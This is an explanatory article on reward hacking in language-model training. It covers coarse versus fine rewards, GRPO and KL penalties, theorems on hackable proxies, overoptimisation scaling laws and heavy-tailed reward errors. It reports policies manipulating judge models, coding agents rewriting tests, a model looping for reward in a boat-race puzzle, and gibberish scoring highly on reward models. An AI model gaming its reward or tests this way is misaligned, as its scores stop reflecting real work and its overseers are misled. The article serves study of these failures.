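# Goodhart effects in reward-model training: how coarse and fine reward signals are exploited

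## How rewards train language models, and what makes a reward coarse or fine

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers have used the method since about 2022 to turn text predictors into chat assistants, and more recently to make models better at mathematics and programming.

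Trainers want a model's responses to meet a true objective, which might be to be correct, honest and useful to the person who asked. Nobody can compute that for every response in a training run, so trainers maximise a proxy reward, a number that they can compute and that agrees with the true objective most of the time. The proxy reward can rise because the model gets better at the task, or because it drifts towards responses whose proxy reward is too high. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering, or failing to serve, the true objective.

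Proxies differ in how finely they distinguish between responses. Some only pass or fail a response, some score it to several decimals, some grade every line of an argument, and some add up the items a response meets on a checklist. Granularity affects which responses a proxy overrates, and so what training can exploit.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In each round of training, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, the scorer gives each one a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring responses more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy.

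The reward is almost the only information about a response's quality that the training update uses. If a careful proof and a lucky guess get the same reward, training reinforces them equally.

### Reward models and verifiers

One common scorer is a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its training data are human comparisons: annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the network's two scores into a prediction of that choice:

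P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that annotators prefer A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 95% if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices the annotators made. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure constrains only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

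A reward model may score a response at 2.31, but annotators only choose between two texts. The network produces its continuous scale by fitting a great many of these choices at once, so small differences in score may reflect quality, annotators' habits, or accidents of the fit. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the score as at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs.

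A verifier instead decides whether a response passes, either as a whole or on one criterion. Most verifiers are programs that compare a final answer with a known solution or run submitted code against tests, but a language model with grading instructions can also be used. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, a response receives a reward of 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

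A reward model therefore predicts a preference, while a verifier checks a stated condition. The reward model can score a poem or a condolence letter, which has no reference answer, but its score can be wrong. The verifier may check its condition perfectly, but that condition may be narrower than what the trainers want. Liu and colleagues also note that rule-based verifiers need problems with accessible answers, and that many give feedback only at the end of a solution, leaving the intermediate steps ungraded.

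### How a score becomes an update

Many recent training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the AI company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage is how many standard deviations a response scored above or below its group's mean. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the loss function used in this kind of training, includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

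Suppose a verifier gives four responses rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four responses pass, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update, even if one response was much better argued than the rest. Suppose instead that a reward model scores four responses 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. The standard deviation is about 0.007, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4 (provided that the small constant is much smaller than 0.007). Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the size of the gap, so a response only 0.01 above the mean gets a larger advantage than a passing response did in the verifier's mixed group.

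Many training recipes also hold the policy back with a penalty on its KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. The quantity to maximise becomes:

average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting model)

Here β is a number that the trainers choose. Every departure from the starting model incurs a penalty, so it must gain enough reward to offset that penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to guard against overoptimisation, the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the related reason that the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the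 reward model learned to score.

It is unclear how much protection the penalty provides. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that its effect on quality was much like that of stopping training earlier, though they warned that the result could depend on their settings. Some recent work omits the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model for mathematical reasoning against a rule-based verifier.

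### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The gap between proxy and objective is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. Lambert traces the popular wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

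Neither wording explains why the measure stops working. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. All four can occur in language-model training, often together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. In the simplest model the proxy equals the true goal plus a random error, and whoever picks the highest proxy values picks large errors along with real quality. Sample a hundred answers from a chatbot, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and the winner will be partly good and partly lucky. Gao and colleagues work out how much of the gain is real when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, this much true quality:

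variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of each extra proxy point reflects true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has this effect. The effect is fairly mild in this model, because true quality keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Quality would fall only if there were some other cause or the errors had a different distribution.

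*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers were better among the responses annotators compared. The reward model learns that longer is better, and training pushes answers to lengths no annotator saw, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to be the main cause of the falls in quality they measured.

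*Causal* Goodhart arises when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, informativeness may make answers both longer and better, while length itself does not improve them. A policy that pads its answers then raises its score without adding information, even at ordinary lengths.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when a second agent, whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure, breaks the link between the measure and the intended goal. In language-model training, the second agent is the policy when it manipulates its own scorer. Gao and colleagues did not expect to observe this in 2022 because they judged their models too weak for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists manipulation of judging models and the rewriting of tests by coding agents among the typical patterns. "Adversarial" need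 not imply malice here, because it is enough that tampering earned reward and training made it more likely.

How bad the result gets depends on the measure's errors as well as on the mechanism. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. A measure that is slightly wrong everywhere may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is almost always right but occasionally very wrong.

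### Three dimensions of granularity

"Coarse" and "fine" can refer to at least three properties of a reward.

Score resolution is the number of distinct values the reward can take. A pass/fail verifier gives two possible values, and scoring code by the fraction of ten tests it passes gives eleven. A reward model's scores are, for practical purposes, continuous.

Temporal granularity is how much of the response each reward covers: the whole response, a single step or a single token. An outcome reward scores the result, while a process reward scores each intermediate step, given the problem and the steps before it.

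Criterion granularity is the number of separately judged criteria used to assess a response. An overall score has one criterion, while a rubric might have five or fifty. Trainers usually combine the rubric's scores into one total before updating the model.

A reward can be fine in one respect and coarse in others. The usual reward model has very high score resolution, but it combines all criteria into a single number for the whole response. Changing one dimension can also change another. Five equally weighted pass/fail criteria can produce six different totals, so a trainer who adds criteria also raises the score resolution, perhaps unintentionally.

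### One answer under four rewards

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Simplify 16/64" with "Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. That leaves 1/4." The answer is correct, but the method is invalid because crossing out shared digits gives the wrong value for nearly every other fraction. The table compares this response with two others. One divides top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. The other does the same after complimenting the user on the question. The rubric has five items of equal weight: the answer equals 1/4, the fraction is in lowest terms, the response shows working, every operation is valid, and nothing superfluous appears. The continuous scores are invented, for a reward model whose annotators favored responses with compliments.

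| Reward | Crosses out the sixes | Divides by 16 | Compliments, then divides by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail on the final answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous score | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Score for each of two steps | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Five-item rubric | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Pass/fail grading does not penalize the bogus method. If these three responses formed a GRPO group, all the advantages would be zero, and training on such groups would never teach the policy to divide properly.

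The continuous score separates all three responses and ranks the bogus method last, but the advantages come to about −1.1, −0.2 and +1.3. Training would make the compliment more common and the plain, valid answer slightly less likely, because that answer scores just below the group's mean. A trainer also can't tell from the single number whether the method or the compliment changed it.

Step scores locate the error if they measure whether each step is valid. Liu and colleagues note that some step labels instead measure how much a step is expected to contribute to the final answer. Under that definition, crossing out the sixes could score well, because here it leads to 1/4. The compliment isn't a reasoning step, so it doesn't affect these scores. That is harmless unless compliments become a habit that users dislike.

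The rubric records both faults, but the total score doesn't show which fault each response has. The invalid method and the needless compliment each lower the score by one point, so the two responses tie at four out of five, although a mathematics teacher would consider the invalid method far worse. Trainers could break this tie by weighting the items differently if they knew beforehand which faults would matter.

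The example raises concerns about both coarse and fine rewards. A coarse reward gives the same score to some responses whose differences matter. Wang and colleagues describe the general case, where a proxy maps many behaviours onto one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward and training drifts to whichever is easier to produce. Finer scores can reward partial progress and tell a good answer from a great one, but they also separate some responses over differences that do not matter. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy can learn to exploit these spurious differences, so they do not simply average out as noise during training.

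## Why ignoring distinctions rarely makes a reward safe

Removing distinctions from a reward rarely guarantees that raising it will never make the policy worse. A trainer might drop terms that are hard to measure, or round the score so that roughly equal responses tie, to keep training from exploiting differences in score that do not matter. But Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, when policies can vary their probabilities freely, the guarantee holds only if the simplified reward ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same value.

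"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" starts with a robot that can clean any of three rooms. Suppose its owner values cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the proxy and lowers the owner's value. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much.

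Whether rounding is safe also depends on the exact values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 never reverses the owner's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, 2 to 1, even though the owner values the kitchen more, 3 to 2.5.

### Hackable, unhackable and simplified rewards

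Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are *unhackable* on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy value while lowering the true value. This definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal values to policies whose true values differ, or different values to policies whose true values are equal.

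A *simplification* is stricter. It must never reverse the true order, must keep every true tie, and must rate as equal at least two policies that differ in true value. Trainers hope a coarse reward will do this. Skalse and colleagues compare it to quantilization, a proposal to pick at random from the top few per cent of policies instead of taking the best, because equating the values of those top policies would have a similar effect.

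### Three responses and a pass mark

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. A is excellent (true value 3), B is mediocre (2) and C is useless (0). A coarse proxy passes A and B and fails C.

| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 1 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A 90% of the time, C 10% | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Among the three fixed choices, the proxy is a simplification because it treats A and B as equal and reverses no rankings. It is no longer one when the policy in the last row is included, since moving from that policy to "always B" raises the proxy from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2.7 to 2. The same reversal happens for any mixture of A and C in which A's share is above two thirds and below one. The difference between A and B matters once a policy trades quality against the risk of failure.

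Language models are randomised policies of this sort, so mixtures are the normal case.

A finer score for B would help, but only one value removes the problem entirely. If A stays at 1, C stays at 0 and B scores exactly 2/3, the proxy is one third of the true value and no reversal is possible. If B scores 0.7, reversals remain, but a switch to B can lower the true value by at most 0.1, whereas the pass mark allowed a loss of almost 1. The definition still classes both the pass mark and the 0.7 proxy as hackable.

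### Why the problem is general

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning one where every small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all randomised policies is an example. On any such set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. A simplification treats some policies as equal that the original reward ranks differently, so the only unhackable simplification is the useless one that gives every policy the same value.

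The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state (with later steps usually counting for less). All policies with the same true value therefore lie on a flat surface, as do all policies with the same proxy value. If the two surfaces through a policy cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where the proxy value is higher and the true value lower, or the reverse. An open set of policies always includes some nearby policy in that wedge, so the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same surfaces, and so the same ties. Since they also never order two policies oppositely, they rank all policies the same way.

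Each policy over the three responses can be drawn as a point in a triangle with corners A, B and C. The policies that the proxy scores the same as B lie on the edge from B to A. The policies that the true reward scores the same as B lie on a line from B to the point on edge AC where A has a share of two thirds. The 90/10 mixture lies between these two lines.

Skalse and colleagues prove that it does not help to consider only policies that already do well, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still contain open sets. A policy that gives A 99% of the time and C 1% belongs to both sets, and switching from it to B still lowers the true value from 2.97 to 2.

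Fine rewards are no safer under this theorem. Suppose two responses are each worth 3 and a third is useless, worth 0. A reward model scores the first two 3 and 4, and the useless one 0. Always giving the first response has a proxy reward and a true value of 3. Giving the overrated response 90% of the time and the useless one 10% of the time raises the proxy reward to 3.6 but lowers the true value to 2.7.

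For their theorem, Skalse and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there is more than one action, and that every state is reachable. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit meets these conditions if the state is the text so far. It is less clear whether the network can represent an open set of policies. It has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so its policies form only a small part of the space of all policies. The theory is incomplete for infinite sets of policies without an open subset. Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a simplification and one that does not. The pass-mark example doesn't need an open set, however, as long as the network can come close to "always B" and to one suitable mixture of A and C.

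### Finite sets of policies

The result changes if there are only finitely many policies. As long as at least two of them have different visit counts, every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids constant rewards. The order of two policies has to flip along the way, and they tie just before it does. At the first such tie, the reward gives equal scores to policies that the true reward ranked differently, but it has not reversed any ranking. In the example, raising B's score from 2 to 3 makes it tie with A. The scores are then 3, 3 and 0, which are the pass mark's scores multiplied by three.

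A simplification must also preserve every tie in true value, so its existence requires a further condition. Skalse and colleagues group the policies by true value and count the independent directions in which visit counts vary within the groups. A simplification exists exactly when this number is at least two less than the number of independent directions among the visit counts of all the policies. If no two policies have the same true value, a simplification always exists.

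But a trainer can't freely choose which distinctions to ignore. If the cleaning robot's owner decides the attic doesn't matter once the other rooms are clean, the attic's reward has to be zero, so the attic doesn't matter in any other case either. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found orderings of the four deterministic policies in which the bottom two could tie but the middle two could not. Forcing any three to tie made the fourth tie as well.

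The theorem applies to choosing from a finite set, such as picking one finished model from a shortlist of ten, but not to training a model. Even for the shortlist, it guarantees only that a safe coarse proxy exists. The trainer would need to know how the ten models truly rank to recognise that proxy.

### Whether training makes the bad move

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't show whether training will find the harmful switch or how much true value would be lost. Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that nobody worries about. A robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, with a poor dishwashing score and an enormous true value. That possibility makes the pair hackable, but training on dishes is very unlikely to produce it. They suggest that later work ignore small reversals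 or weight each one by how likely training is to produce it. Elsewhere in the paper they say that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a theorem about possible reversals.

In the pass-mark example, ordinary training would probably do no harm. Suppose the policy is at 90% A and 10% C, and GRPO samples nine As and one C. Each A gets an advantage of about +0.33 and the C gets −3. B does not appear, so training does not reinforce it. C becomes rarer and the true value rises towards 3.

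This depends on whether the model can stop producing C and still produce A. Suppose instead that A comes from an ambitious method that fails one time in ten, producing C, while B comes from a safe method that always passes. The choice is now between methods. The average proxy reward is 0.9 for the ambitious method and 1 for the safe one, so training shifts the model towards the safe method, and the average true value falls from 2.7 to 2.

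Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically when optimizing a proxy reward starts to lower the true reward. The possible state-action visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy from the interior also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy hits a face and can only slide along it. Sliding may lower the true reward, and each new face brings another chance of this. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small, and more likely late in training, when each further move gains less proxy reward.

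The effect appears if we change the example slightly, raising B's proxy reward to 1.1 and leaving A at 1 and C at 0. From the 90/10 mixture, steepest ascent removes C and reaches the edge of the triangle at about 94% A and 6% B, where the true value has risen to 2.94. After that, the proxy reward can increase only by replacing A with B, which lowers the true value to 2. With the original tie, the ascent would have stopped at the edge, because merging A and B removed the incentive to move between them. Viswanathan and colleagues seek this sort of benefit from well-placed rounding.

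Karwowski and colleagues turn the geometry into a stopping rule. A trainer who believes that the angle is at most θ should stop once

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's vector

where both the distance and the vector belong to the space of visit counts. Up to that point, every true reward within the angle θ has been rising too. In the example the angle is about 24 degrees and the threshold comes to 0.35. The first stretch gains 0.86 per unit of distance and the slide along the edge gains 0.07, so the rule stops at the edge, with the true value at its peak.

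The tests used small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems, and proxies blended from pairs of random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it halts as soon as any possible true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy might decline. It also requires a valid bound on that angle. The 19.3% depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. The runs do show that a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be heavily optimised without the true reward falling.

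Çağatan and Zhao (2026) provide more direct evidence on language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They rewrote a set of small grid puzzles as text, each with a reward the model observes and a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. In one puzzle, a boat race, GPT-5-mini collected reward by stepping back and forth between two squares instead of going round the track. Reinforcement learning on smaller models widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the models settled on a locally rewarding strategy before they found a safer one. The puzzles' designers had built these gaps in deliberately, so the result shows that training can find an available exploit, but not how common exploits are in ordinary rewards.

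### Measuring against a starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that Skalse and colleagues' standard is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones. Designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen, so Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a *base policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. It is hackable if some policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy.

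One traffic simulator used average speed as a proxy for short commutes. When people drive normally, higher average speeds usually come with shorter commutes. An optimised controller made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

This definition comes with a guarantee. Let σ be each reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

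true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, under the new policy, of (new probability / base probability) − 1. On the base policy's behaviour, the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward has a variance of 1 − r² (in standardised units), so a shift of a given size can inflate that part by only a limited amount.

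In the pass-mark example, suppose the base policy gives A 85% of the time, B 5% and C 10%. Its average true value is 2.65, and the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.97. Two changes to this policy raise the proxy to its maximum of 1. Dropping C while keeping A and B in proportion has a χ² of only 0.11, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.24 (the actual gain is 0.29). Switching entirely to B has a χ² of 19, because B was rare, and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.66 (the actual loss is 0.65). The proxy scores the two new policies equally, but a penalty on distance from the base policy favours the one that only drops C.

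The guarantee covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. If the base never gave B, the correlation would be a perfect 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing about B. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation below 1, there are cases where the formula can't certify any improvement even though some policy improves on the base in both rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) nevertheless adopts this weaker standard and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense.

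Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot, using a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, the kind of fall Gao and colleagues had measured. With the usual KL penalty the score rose to 16.81, and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation of 0.27 among the KL runs, but staying near the base policy clearly mattered a great deal. These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify from the larger model's scores, whereas a trainer without access to the true reward would have to guess the best strength.

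## Learned scores under increasing optimisation

Optimising a policy against a reward model usually improves its responses at first and later makes them worse. Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot reached this later stage when trained without a penalty. Researchers had often seen this pattern before 2022, but measuring it requires many quality judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a large reward model instead of human annotators.

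### The gold-model experiment

The large model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT work, supplied the gold reward. In each comparison between two responses to a prompt, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using the gold score only to track the quality of the policy's responses.

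Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they kept the policy's weights fixed, sampled n responses and selected the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they updated the weights using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), mostly without a KL penalty.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 gave a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this above the sponge, so its scores can be wrong too. The experiment measures how far the proxy and gold scores diverge but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure any further gap between the gold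 model and what people want.

### Where the gold score peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Averaged over many prompts, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain declines. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold very close to that point.

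The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the distance follows from n alone. Rank every response the policy might give by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of responses that a given one beats. For an ordinary response u is uniform between 0 and 1, while the winner of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the winner's average of log(n·u^(n−1)). Since its average of log u is −1/n, this comes to

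KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-100, that is 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.615, so d is about 1.90. Best-of-1,000 gives 2.43 and best-of-60,000 only 3.16.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about best-of-147, with a gain of 1. Best-of-100 gains almost as much. Best-of-60,000 has a much higher proxy score, but its gold score gain is only 0.66.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula can therefore predict results beyond the data used to choose it, at least for this family of models.

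### What moved the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the peak. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's position, a modest fall in β moves the peak a long way. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20.

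More comparisons also helped, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

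The KL penalty left the gold score at any given distance unchanged, so it worked much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores.

They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during the run. If k retrainings divide the distance d equally and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The gain can't keep growing with k indefinitely, because the formula fails for very short distances. They did not test this estimate.

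Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues report that it still degrades in a similar way at high KL divergence.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

The 2022 experiment left open how far to optimise when a given number of comparisons is available. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

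σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound has two parts. First, a policy that stays within K of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect scorer. For best-of-100 this limit is 2.69σ, while choosing the truly best of 100 normally distributed responses gains about 2.51σ. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant. The trainer knows nothing about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those with evidence.

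Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that K should grow like log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. In their theoretical model, the comparisons used to train a reward model limit how much real quality its scores can add, however many decimal places those scores have.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-N to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √log M line still explained about 95% when simulated annotator noise flipped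 a third of the labels.

In these results, returns to data clearly diminish steeply, but √log M is less clearly the right curve. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the same test and did very slightly better than √log M with noisy labels. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the larger proxies better. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because a 500-fold increase in data multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

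The main advance on the 2022 account is a rule for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. But the rule describes the height of the peak and gives little information about the fall after it. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward, so the curve flattens instead of turning down. The downturn that Gao and colleagues observed must come from something the construction leaves out, probably the mistakes a trained network makes on unfamiliar text.

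The simplified model also ignores generalisation. In it, a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared, while a real reward model applies what it has learned to new prompts, as the proxies in the experiment did. Finally, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses but did not train a policy, so their rule for K, a theoretical recommendation, still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

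### Rare responses with enormous scores

A reward model's score usually has no upper limit. Training maximises the average score, and one enormous score can raise it as much as small increases across thousands of responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this makes a KL penalty ineffective.

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches that average while staying within that divergence of the starting policy.

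The proof takes all responses scoring above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each scores more than t, they add about c or more to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence for a gain of at least 10 with two kinds of tail. In the heavy-tailed case the chance of a score above x is x^−3, and in the light-tailed case it is e^−x.

| Threshold | New share of responses above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
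|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its exploit rarer and more extreme until it adds almost no KL divergence. Nearly all its responses are then the same as before training. If the true value V is light-tailed, such a small divergence can't change V's average much, so the proxy reward rises sharply while the true value stays about the same. Raising the penalty's coefficient β does not help, because there is hardly any divergence to penalise.

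The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary training run would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

They also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without bound. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting for those scores brings the average quality back to mediocre.

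Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random token sequences and for a chatbot's responses looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one for 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 with a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence.

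That search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, report that a top-ranked reward model gave two sets of optimised gibberish average scores of about +34 and +44, compared with +17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5. Some texts therefore score far above the normal range. Whether they undermine a KL penalty depends on how improbable they are under the starting policy, and gibberish is normally very improbable.

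If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are dependent, because the features that earn a response an undeserved score also make the response worse. They don't rule out that OpenAI's models had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### Putting a limit on the score

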